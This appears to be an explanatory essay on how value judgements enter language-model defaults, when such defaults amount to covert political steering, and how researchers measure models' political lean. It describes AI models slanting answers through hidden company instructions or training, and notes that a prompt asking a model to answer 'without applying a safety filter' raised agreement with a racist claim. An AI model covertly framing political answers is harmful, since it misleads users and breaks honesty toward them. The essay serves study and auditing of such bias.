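# Value-Laden Defaults and Covert Political Steering in AI Models

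## What is a model default, and how do values get into it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models, and people use them to look things up, summarise the news, draft letters and talk about politics. Most requests leave many details unspecified. Someone who asks for a summary of a news story rarely says which side should come first or how strong the verbs should be, so these details depend on the model's training and set-up. When people disagree politically about such a detail, the result reflects a value judgement, even if nobody meant to make one. One worry is that models may lean towards one side of political disputes by accident. Another is that whoever controls a model could tilt it on purpose without the public noticing.

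A default is what a model does when neither the user nor the operator has given it a relevant instruction. The user is the person typing. The operator is a business that builds a product on someone else's model, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot (OpenAI's documents call it a "developer"). The AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, trains the model. AI companies and operators both give standing instructions through the system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and is usually hidden from the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", meaning that an explicit instruction replaces them.

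Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a train drivers' strike. The drivers want a 9 per cent pay rise, and the rail company has offered 4. Prices have gone up 12 per cent since their last one, drivers still earn well above the average wage, and commuters are facing a third day without trains. The model could accurately write, "Drivers whose pay has fallen behind prices have walked out after an offer of 4 per cent." It could also accurately write, "A strike by well-paid drivers seeking 9 per cent has stranded commuters for a third day."

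Both summaries are true, but they leave a reader with different sympathies. They use different words ("walked out", "stranded"), and one opens with the grievance while the other opens with the drivers' good pay. Each stresses one side's best fact and omits the other's. Communication researchers call this framing, which means selecting and stressing some true aspects of a matter so that readers more easily reach one interpretation. A longer summary could include more of the facts, but it would still have to put one of them first. Refusing is also a choice, because a model that declines to discuss the strike but summarises a company merger treats labour disputes as the more sensitive subject.

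### From training text to memory

The first choices come in pretraining, when an AI company trains the model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The model learns facts and grammar, along with the phrases people usually use to discuss strikes, taxes or migration. Company staff decide what to collect and what to filter out, mostly for quality rather than politics. The people who wrote the pages had no say in this, and most did not know about it. A few models come with open training data, but outsiders do not know exactly what went into the leading commercial ones.

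Some of those writers work for governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue from six studies that state control of the press already shapes what models write. They matched 1.64 per cent of the documents in a public Chinese-language training set to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a filter on official domains would miss most of them. Waight and colleagues think the effect on models has so far been unintentional, but worry that governments will now see a reason to pursue it.

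Next comes post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The company first has the model imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then brings in preference ratings. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the usual scheme. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a person ranks them, and engineers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the rankings. If r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

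P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

so a lead of one point means roughly a 73 per cent chance. Further training then pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers. In a common variant another AI model does the ranking. Raters may believe they are judging clarity, but one who finds "well-paid drivers" unfair will probably mark that summary down, and the score keeps no record of the reason. The AI company picks the raters and writes their instructions, and for commercial models it generally keeps the ratings to itself.

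Written guidelines are a much more deliberate layer. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's document "plays a crucial role in our training process", and OpenAI trains and tests its models against its own Model Spec. Both texts are public, but they describe intended behaviour, and both companies say that their models' actual behaviour may differ. OpenAI lists ways this happens, including training that inadvertently teaches the wrong thing. It also concedes that what "helpful and safe" means in a given case is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that a more intelligent model would not settle the question.

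The system prompt takes effect after training and can be changed without retraining. An AI company or an operator writes it in ordinary language, always on purpose. If the rail company in the example ran a chatbot, it could add an instruction to say "disruption" instead of "strike", and every customer would get that wording. Strictly speaking, the wording would no longer be a default, because the operator had given an instruction, but a customer who couldn't see the system prompt would be unable to tell which it was.

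Many chatbots also search the web and write from the pages they find. Search software ranks the pages, the AI company or operator may favour or block certain sites, and publishers decide whether to give the software access. Waight and colleagues point out that traditional high-quality publishers are making their work harder to access while governments give theirs away. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state-media articles, shows that Russia's English-language state outlets cover international affairs broadly, whereas Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. An English search about a third country is presumably more likely to turn up Russian coverage than Ukrainian. Users can check the links where a product displays them, but they don't see which pages the search left out.

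Memory is the most personal layer. Some products keep notes from a user's earlier chats or let the user write standing instructions, and both feed into later conversations. Users know what instructions they wrote, but software selects the notes under rules that the AI company sets. Even a user who can read all the notes cannot tell which one influenced a particular answer. A passing mention of union membership months ago might change how the model summarises a strike. Published guidelines help less here, since OpenAI says its Model Spec describes the model and "not the entire product".

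### Which layers produce political lean?

Mainstream models tend to score left of centre on political questionnaires, and researchers have been trying to find out where this lean comes from. In 2023, Feng and colleagues traced political bias from pretraining data into language models, and then into the tasks people use them for. Newer open models let researchers inspect training data directly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training sets of three model families and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in pretraining text. In the one family whose post-training data they could examine, it was over six to one in the example answers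 and over four to one in the preference data, though political documents of either kind were rarer there.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in training data with those of models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was nearly as high for most base models, which have only been through pretraining, as for finished models. These results support the pretraining explanation, but each correlation rests on only eight points, and nobody retrained a model on rebalanced text to see whether its stances changed. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative.

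Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra pretraining on news that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. So a small amount of extra pretraining text can shift a model's political answers. It is still an inference that ordinary web text is what puts Western models left of centre.

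There is also good evidence that values get in through the example answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four small open models on two popular datasets, neither of which was designed to teach politics, and tracked the models' stances on 550 value-laden questions during training. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and 72 per cent of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67 per cent of its relevant answers supported whatever the topic was. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised one model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca instead made it more supportive of immigration.

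Standard preference data shifted stances much less, although one method still raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the preferred and rejected answers in such data differ mostly in style and length, and seldom in stance. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shifted stances substantially.

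Training on human ratings doesn't erase the values a model learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Given a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". The pretrained models already showed this difference. Elle found that seven reward models consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others', and that they most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. This complicates the popular view that models get their politics from progressive raters.

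The most controlled comparison so far is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three open models on answers to survey questions that divide most Democrats from most Republicans, using eleven mixtures that ranged from all Republican to all Democratic. On questions that the training covered, the models typically became more lopsided than their data. When 70 per cent of the answers were Democratic, for example, a model would side with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time. Having the models reason before answering reduced this exaggeration. A second round of training on example answers, split about evenly between the parties, brought a slanted model back to balance, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same even split left it close to where it had started.

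Some researchers put more weight on what companies are aiming for. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put survey questions to 43 models from 2023 and 2024, found that neither size nor openness predicted behaviour well, and concluded that alignment choices and institutional setting probably matter more. They reached this conclusion by elimination, but did not compare training data. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that the goals of alignment, chiefly that a model be helpful, honest and harmless, correlate with left-leaning principles. This may be partly right, but a lot depends on whose harms the guidelines list. These goals also cannot be the whole cause if most of Ceron and colleagues' base models already leaned left before alignment.

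Most likely, a model picks up an initial lean from web text, a fairly small set of example answers turns that lean into the stance users see, and preference training either leaves that stance unchanged or strengthens it. But most of the evidence for this comes from small open models, and a large AI company could deliberately use training to remove a lean or add one.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly a developer can change a model's defaults. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts that in July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version named low fertility instead. Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of Grok's wider move to the right. An edited system prompt could equally explain the one-day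 change, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which method xAI used.

Changing a chatbot's sources, however, may do little to shift its political leaning. Brookings also tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, which runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets in every answer and still scored left of centre on both quizzes in the study.

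### Why scale matters

A biased reporter reaches one paper's readers, and other reporters' different biases partly offset that bias, but a model's default appears in every conversation that leaves the same point open. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. If one user in a thousand asked about the train strike, ChatGPT would still write about a million summaries in a week. Their wording would vary because models choose words partly at random, but a bias they shared would not average out.

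This makes a default more like a policy than like one person's opinion. A small group sets it, deliberately or without noticing that there is a choice to make, and it then applies to everyone who doesn't ask for something else. Few people will ask, at least partly because nothing in the strike summary shows that another was possible. Because defaults affect so many people, there is also good reason to have well-chosen ones, and OpenAI defends them by saying they make behaviour predictable "at scale".

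A default can also spread beyond the company that trained it into a model. AI companies often train small models on the output of larger ones. When Liu and colleagues did this with their slanted models, the smaller models acquired the slant too, even though the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

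## What makes a default covert steering?

Every answer relies on some defaults, and any default can influence people, so an objection to a default has to be to the particular kind of influence it has. As a first attempt, covert steering is influence on people's opinions whose direction or source is hidden from them. A secret instruction to make one party look bad clearly qualifies. So does a political lean that a model picked up from web text without anyone at the AI company choosing it, though it is much less obvious that anyone did wrong in that case. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades, mostly in work on manipulation and more recently in work on nudges, which are small, deliberate changes to how a choice is presented, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen.

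### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. They count an influence as hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. People who later learn that they were manipulated feel "played". Persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which takes away their options, both usually happen in the open.

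Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but a manipulator can also stick to true statements. Susser and colleagues include framing among the methods because it can exploit the mental shortcuts people rely on. They don't object to nutrition labels, which are visible and help people think. They find the canteen shelf plausibly manipulative because it works outside the customer's awareness and takes advantage of a bias. They think a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, but that some harm remains even when the target ends up better off, because the target has acted for reasons that were not really their own.

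Much of this fits chatbots well, because users see little of what shaped an answer. Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing the technologies they use every day and focus only on the content. A slant in a familiar assistant's summary is presumably harder to spot than the same slant in a newspaper whose politics everyone knows.

The part about exploiting weaknesses fits less well. Someone who knows little about housing policy and trusts a usually reliable source isn't making a mistake, even if the source is slanted this time. The definition also requires intention, so an accidental slant would not be manipulation, however many people it influenced. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, also question whether manipulation damages autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to make their own decisions. They reply that manipulation can leave its target fully autonomous,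 and that researchers would have to show any loss of autonomy by experiment.

### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk also argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can recognize the guilt trip and still give in to it. In another of Klenk's cases, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She begins to doubt her plans even though she knows exactly how the targeting works.

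Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to these cases. If manipulation had to be successfully hidden, whether an act counted as manipulation would depend on how alert the target was. Klenk expects this view to lead to bad policy, with governments teaching the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who play them. The argument seems right for AI, because a company that plants a slant treats the users who notice it the same way as those who don't.

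Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be to do so. Klenk first called this carelessness but now prefers "indifference", because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "carelessness" suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. To apply the definition to a designer, we can ask whether they would have chosen the method even if it revealed no reasons to anyone. Suppose a company has its model open every answer about housing with the tenants' side. The company is manipulating readers if it chose that order because it wins people over, even if it says so openly, but not if it chose the order because it helps readers follow the argument.

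The definition is very broad. Klenk accepts that it would count a lot of ordinary selling as manipulation, and answers that manipulation isn't always wrong. The definition also helps less with accidental leans than it first appears to, because the manipulator still has to aim at some effect. A company whose model leans by accident doesn't want to change anyone's mind about housing. It may well want users to like the answers and come back, and if it trains for that without caring whether the answers inform anyone, it is being manipulative about their loyalty. The claim that it is manipulating their politics would need further argument.

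The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most other theories of manipulation into accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, has little to do with a summary of housing policy. Trickery is more relevant, because some accounts of it include distorted attention as well as false belief. In Robert Noggle's early version, attention is distorted when a person dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice. Selective emphasis can produce almost exactly this distortion without a single false sentence.

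Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whether the manipulator must consider the belief or reason faulty or whether it must actually be faulty. If the manipulator's opinion sets the standard, staff who sincerely believe that one housing policy is best and secretly instruct the model to stress its benefits have tricked nobody. That is hard to accept, which is a good reason to check answers against the evidence rather than the sincerity of the people who shaped them.

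In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead defines influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. This definition depends heavily on what counts as sufficient. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Felicia Ackerman's view that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. It also describes Barnhill's more practical suggestion of identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. For AI defaults, this looks more promising than waiting for an agreed definition.

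### The publicity test

The publicity test is whether someone could openly describe an influence to the people it affects and still defend it. Applying the test does not require a definition of manipulation. Immanuel Kant proposed an early version in 1795, holding that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the political philosopher John Rawls later wanted the rules of a just society to be public in the sense that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else knows them too.

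In *Nudge*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised nudges, turn this into a safeguard. They take from Rawls a "publicity principle", which in its simplest form bans a government from choosing any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Part of their case is practical, since a government with an indefensible policy faces embarrassment or worse if the policy comes out. An AI company can apply the same test by asking whether it could tell users which way it has tilted an answer, and why, and still defend having done so.

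The test is useful, but a description that is too general can pass it too easily. "We shape our model's answers to be helpful" would upset nobody, whereas "we play down the landlords' case in the month before a housing referendum" would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on publicity identifies this problem in Kant's version of the test and expresses doubt that it has a general solution. Requiring every detail would condemn too much, because a police raid may be just even though announcing its date would make it fail. For political defaults, the description should at least name the topic and the direction of the tilt, since a user would need both to allow for it.

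Another problem with testing whether an influence would survive exposure is that strong actors pass more easily than weak ones. The entry on publicity makes this point about despots, who can announce all sorts of things because nobody can stop them. An AI company with few serious rivals might similarly disclose an unpopular slant and lose hardly any customers.

The simplest version also doesn't require anyone to be told anything. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, separate four things that people mean when they call a nudge transparent:

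- the nudger would be able or willing to defend it publicly;
- the nudger has actually disclosed it;
- the person on the receiving end could easily notice it;
- that person has in fact noticed it.

Under Thaler and Sunstein's principle, a government need only be willing or able to defend its policy. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom De Marco and Douglas quote, think this is too weak. They want governments to actually tell people about attempts to shape their choices, even if that makes the attempts less effective.

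The worry that defaults work less well when disclosed now looks exaggerated. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". *Warning*, by Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), describes a report on nudging that treated covertness as a main ground for objection but still accepted a weak kind of openness, in which a perceptive person could spot the nudge, partly because fuller disclosure might make nudges less effective. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, a meta-analysis of 117 effect sizes from 23 publications, found that transparent nudges changed behaviour somewhat more than covert ones, and that transparency made no difference to other outcomes. These studies did not test slanted political text, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

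This is useful to someone who wants to nudge people towards pensions or vegetables, but it also means that disclosure may not protect the public, because a disclosed influence can still work. It can also still wrong people, as the example of Janice's father shows. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the manipulation of choice*, argue that a nudge can satisfy Rawls's publicity principle and still be unacceptable. Even Sunstein, who in an essay for Verfassungsblog calls it pointless to object to nudging as such, warns there that transparent nudges still carry a risk of manipulation. Publicity is therefore best treated as one requirement among several.

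### Six tests for a default

Taken together, these arguments suggest six tests. They can give different answers about the same default, so it helps to apply them separately.

The test of intention is whether someone chose the lean in order to move opinion. Purpose matters even where some influence is inevitable. Some defenders of nudging disagree, arguing that because some framing is unavoidable, choosing a frame on purpose is no worse than leaving it to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a packed subway carriage. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but Jones uses this as cover to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. However, outsiders rarely have evidence of a company's motives, and the test misses leans caused by carelessness. It can also flag harmless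 cases, since a company that trains its model to correct a common medical myth intends to change minds.

Disclosure is easier to check. De Marco and Douglas distinguish the facts that a nudger could disclose. Here, those facts are that the answer opens with the tenants' side, that the order affects readers, and that somebody chose the order for that reason. Users can see only the first for themselves. A notice that "AI can be biased" doesn't help much because it doesn't specify the topic or direction of the bias. Testing for disclosure catches secret instructions but misses slants that a company admits to in a document hardly anyone reads. It also doesn't settle whether an openly declared slant is acceptable.

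Another test is whether users can override the default. De Marco and Douglas argue that people can sometimes resist an influence even if they can't notice it. Chatbots offer a plausible example, since someone who routinely asks for the best case on each side will weaken a slant without ever suspecting one. A model fails this test if it gives a weak version of the other side's case when a user asks for it, or refuses to give one. But the test is of little use to the many people who never ask.

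The standard way to check for equal treatment is a paired-prompt test. A researcher gives the model the same task for two opposing sides, such as a speech for a policy and a speech against it, and compares the quality of the help. Outsiders can do this without knowing the company's motives or seeing the system prompt, which makes it perhaps the most practical of the six. It catches both accidental and deliberate slants, though it can't distinguish them. It misses slants that have no opposing version to compare, such as a habit of raising one side's favourite topics unprompted. It can also indicate a slant where there is none, because sometimes one side has better evidence.

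That is why fit with the evidence needs a test of its own. Several philosophers define manipulation as interference with people's ability to respond to reasons, and they would presumably give this test the most weight. It catches false balance, such as giving a well-refuted theory half the answer, and true facts presented in misleading proportions. It is much less useful for questions about values. Data can't establish how much a current tenant's security should count against a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. For questions like that, equal treatment has to be the main test, and whether full neutrality is possible is a separate problem. The evidence test also depends on someone judging what the evidence shows, and that person may have a political lean too.

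The last test is whether users would object if they learned about the practice. It is the publicity test from the user's side, and it draws on the feeling of having been played that Susser and colleagues describe. It can catch a practice that a company would willingly defend in public. But some people object to accurate answers they dislike, and others don't mind a slant they share. It helps to ask users from both sides, and to ask about the method instead of the conclusion. A person who supports a policy may still be angry to learn that a company secretly arranged for her to hear mostly good things about it.

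### One question about rent control

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether rent control, a legal limit on rents, is a good idea. Suppose also that rent control helps existing tenants stay in their homes but leads landlords to offer fewer homes for rent, and that experts disagree about which effect matters more.

In case (a), the model follows a balanced default. It explains both effects at similar length and adds that the answer depends partly on how much weight one gives to existing tenants versus people still looking for a home. In the other three cases, the user gets the same slanted answer, word for word, with four sentences on tenants who can stay in their homes and half a sentence on supply. In (b), the user had asked the model to play a tenants' campaigner. In (c), the AI company had instructed the model in the hidden system prompt to stress the benefits of rent control. In (d), nobody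 had asked for a slant, and it came from training.

| Test | (a) Balanced default | (b) Persona the user chose | (c) Hidden company instruction | (d) Unintended lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Passes: the aim is to inform | Passes: the user wanted the slant | Fails | Passes, at least until the company learns of the lean |
| Disclosure | Passes if the company publishes its aim | Passes: the user asked for it | Fails | Fails: users get a general warning at most |
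| Override | Passes | Passes: the user can drop the persona | Doubtful: asking for the other side may work, but nothing prompts the user to ask | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Equal treatment | Passes | Passes if a landlords' persona would be as good | Fails | Fails |
| Evidence | Passes | Fails, as the user expects | Fails | Fails |
| Objection | Few users would object | The user would not | Most would, including many who favour rent control | Many would, especially if the company knew |

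The campaigner persona fails the evidence test, but this does no harm because the user knows that campaigners leave things out. So failing a single test isn't enough to make something covert steering. But this defense covers only the person who chose the persona. If the user posts the answer online as a neutral explainer, readers won't know that a campaigner persona produced it, and the user is now the one steering them.

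Most people would condemn the hidden instruction, and most of the theories support that judgment. Its author meant to sway opinion, kept the method secret and didn't care whether users saw the reasons on both sides. Some trickery theorists would excuse a sincere believer who thought the slant was fair, but the instruction would still fail the evidence, disclosure and objection tests.

The hidden instruction and the unintended lean look much alike in the table. They produce the same text, so any test of the answer itself must give the same result for both. Users don't know the cause in either case, just as they didn't know what caused Grok's overnight change. The clear difference between (c) and (d) is what the people at the company intended.

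### A lean that nobody chose

An unintended lean is hard to classify because both simple answers have unattractive consequences. If steering requires intention, a company could shift the views of hundreds of millions of people and bear no responsibility, as long as nobody there planned it. If steering doesn't require intention, then every model with a lean is covertly steering its users. That may well include every model on the market, and the term would no longer distinguish a propagandist from an engineer who trained a model on ordinary web pages.

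Philosophers had already discussed this problem in simpler software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk looks for a kind of influence that is neither intended nor accidental, and discusses generative AI in that context. Preference training arguably produces this kind of influence. Nobody intends the slant, but it isn't pure chance, because the process repeatedly favours the answers that raters liked.

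The entry also mentions the option of asking whether the designers took enough care to avoid manipulative effects. This seems the most useful approach for AI companies. It builds on the philosopher Marcia Baron's argument that a person can manipulate through a mixture of aim and recklessness, without intending to lead anyone astray. It also means that the verdict on an unintended lean can change over time even if the model's answers don't.

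Suppose a company tests its model and finds that it gives the case for rent control far more space than the case against, however users phrase the question. The lean was an accident until then, but if it continues, it does so because the company allows it. The same would apply to a newspaper editor who discovered that faulty software had been cutting short letters from one party's supporters. Nobody would blame the editor for the first week, but if the fault was still there six months later and readers hadn't been told, the lack of any original intent would be a poor defence.

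A company might have decent reasons for not correcting its model's political lean at once. The measurement could be wrong, since it depends on someone's idea of what a balanced answer looks like. Retraining could overshoot or make other answers worse. Changing the lean on purpose is also a political intervention, and a more deliberate one than the accidental lean it corrects. If intention is the only test, a company that corrects its model can look worse than one that does nothing.

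But these are reasons for delay or caution, not secrecy. A company that isn't ready to fix a lean can still publish its topic, direction and approximate size, so that users can allow for it and critics can challenge the measurement. Disclosure wouldn't remove every objection, because influences can work well even when disclosed, and a company that never tried to reduce the lean would still deserve criticism. But it could no longer be accused of hiding the lean. A company that stays silent is at fault because it lets users rely on information it knows to be slanted without telling them.

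A rule that blamed companies only for what they knew would encourage them not to look, so recklessness matters too. A small operator with a few hundred customers can hardly be expected to audit someone else's model for political bias. But an AI company with hundreds of millions of users has the resources to run paired prompts on the main political disputes, and if it avoids doing so, its ignorance is partly its own choice.

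The first definition of covert steering therefore needs tightening. A default is covert steering if it favours one side of a dispute more than the evidence supports, users can't readily find this out, and someone who could change it either introduced the lean to sway opinion or kept quiet after learning of it. Someone who deliberately avoids learning of the lean counts as knowing about it. A lean that nobody has yet had a fair chance to discover is bias rather than steering, though it is still a fault and can mislead people.

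## Which way do current models lean?

Researchers measure a model's political lean in four main ways. They give it a political questionnaire, make it choose between candidates, let it write freely and sort the texts by the position they take, or show its answers to people from different parties and ask which way the answers tilt. These methods measure different things, which is a large part of why the press could report in June 2026 that chatbots lean left and in October that most of them are in the political middle.

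All the tests described here use fixed prompts with no information about the person asking. A model's answers can also change depending on the user, which is a separate problem.

### Questionnaires

The oldest method is to give models political quizzes made for people, usually the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. The test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10. One score runs from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Large chatbots have mostly scored as left-libertarian.

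In 2024, Paul Röttger and several co-authors showed that these results were fragile. Most earlier researchers had forced models to pick one of the four options. Models gave different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and different answers again when they could write freely. Their answers also changed with the way the team forced a choice and with small changes to the wording. AI companies have since replaced the models in that study, but the objection still applies because it concerns the method.

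Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured how much the test's set-up affects the results. They gave the test to eight fairly small open models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 300 configurations. These varied the language (14 in all), the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, their letter or number labels, and several other details. The researchers calculated an average score from the probability the model gave each option, rather than from a written answer.

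Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The instructions and answer format mattered too. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. When models wrote out their answers in English, telling them to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on a four-step scale. A researcher who runs the quiz once, with one prompt, can't tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from choices like these.

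The scoring is also a problem. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the website's unpublished formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", regardless of what the statements said, would score 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis, which would make it look distinctly authoritarian. Researchers can cancel out this habit by reversing the options in half the runs, but then the same model scores in the exact centre and looks like a moderate.

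This happened with the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. It scored close to the centre, but only half of its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as random answers would. In the largest Gemma model, the share was about 70 per cent. So the lean persisted after averaging over hundreds of configurations, and it was clearer in the bigger models, which were better at responding to the statements' content.

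The averaging can't fix the position of zero. The quiz's creators chose the statements 25 years ago, and nothing guarantees that a score of zero matches the average voter of any country today. A score left of zero on the Political Compass therefore doesn't show that a model is left of the public.

Quizzes are more useful for spotting change, because their faults stay roughly the same from one run to the next. Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes and concluded that only Grok's political position had changed much as power shifted in Washington.

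### Ratings by users of both parties

The political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall let readers judge the models' slant, so they did not have to choose a zero point themselves. In 2025 they collected answers from 24 models to prompts on 30 political topics and had 10,007 Americans compare them in pairs, producing 180,126 judgements. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly to the left, and they saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

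The study's most persuasive finding is that many Democrats shared this view. If only Republicans had seen a slant, the most likely explanation would be that people dislike answers that favour their opponents. Still, the ratings measure perceived slant. A reader may see bias in an accurate answer because it contradicts their party's position, and readers' ratings can't establish what the evidence supports. The study also measures slant relative to the centre of American opinion in one particular year.

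Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed models to take a more neutral stance. Readers on average saw less slant and were more interested in using the model again. The improvement seems to have come from more ambivalent wording.

Telling a model to be neutral may soften its answers more than it changes their direction. When Debevc and colleagues told their models to answer as centrists, the largest Gemma model's share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 61 to 21 per cent, but the share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent. On social questions the direction hardly changed. Multiple-choice answers are very different from written ones, so this is only a hint about what a neutrality prompt does in conversation. Still, milder wording might be most of what matters to a user who reads only one answer.

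Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that models are bad at judging whether people would see another model's answer as biased. This is a problem for automated audits, because the largest recent studies collect far more text than people could read and use a model to grade it.

### Written answers sorted by stance

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* tested the models behind six chatbots. Business Today covered the results in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The questions drew on research by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The newspaper used each company's API, the interface through which developers send requests to a model, with personalisation turned off and every answer limited to 30 words. It then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

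AInauten reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between, giving only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in 57 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

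Two chatbots with a conservative reputation leaned left, contrary to their owners' advertising. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but its one-sided answers still leaned left more often than right. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, although Gab says it was built on "conservative principles". According to The Decoder, Grok's result is probably due to training on the same data as other chatbots, or on their output. The same explanation could apply to Truth Social's chatbot, which is also left of centre.

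The 30-word limit affects these figures. Thirty words can fit one argument with a reason or two without reasons, so the test mostly shows what a model says first when space is short. A model that would cover both sides in a longer answer can count as one-sided here. But the limit doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's result, since Gemini covered both sides within the same limit. An answer can also pass as covering both sides even if its argument for one of them is weak.

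*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) combined 3,900 templates from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues to make 2.49 million prompts. Across the ten models tested, a tendency to present just one perspective on an issue was common and persistent. All ten leaned more towards the Democrats than the Republicans.

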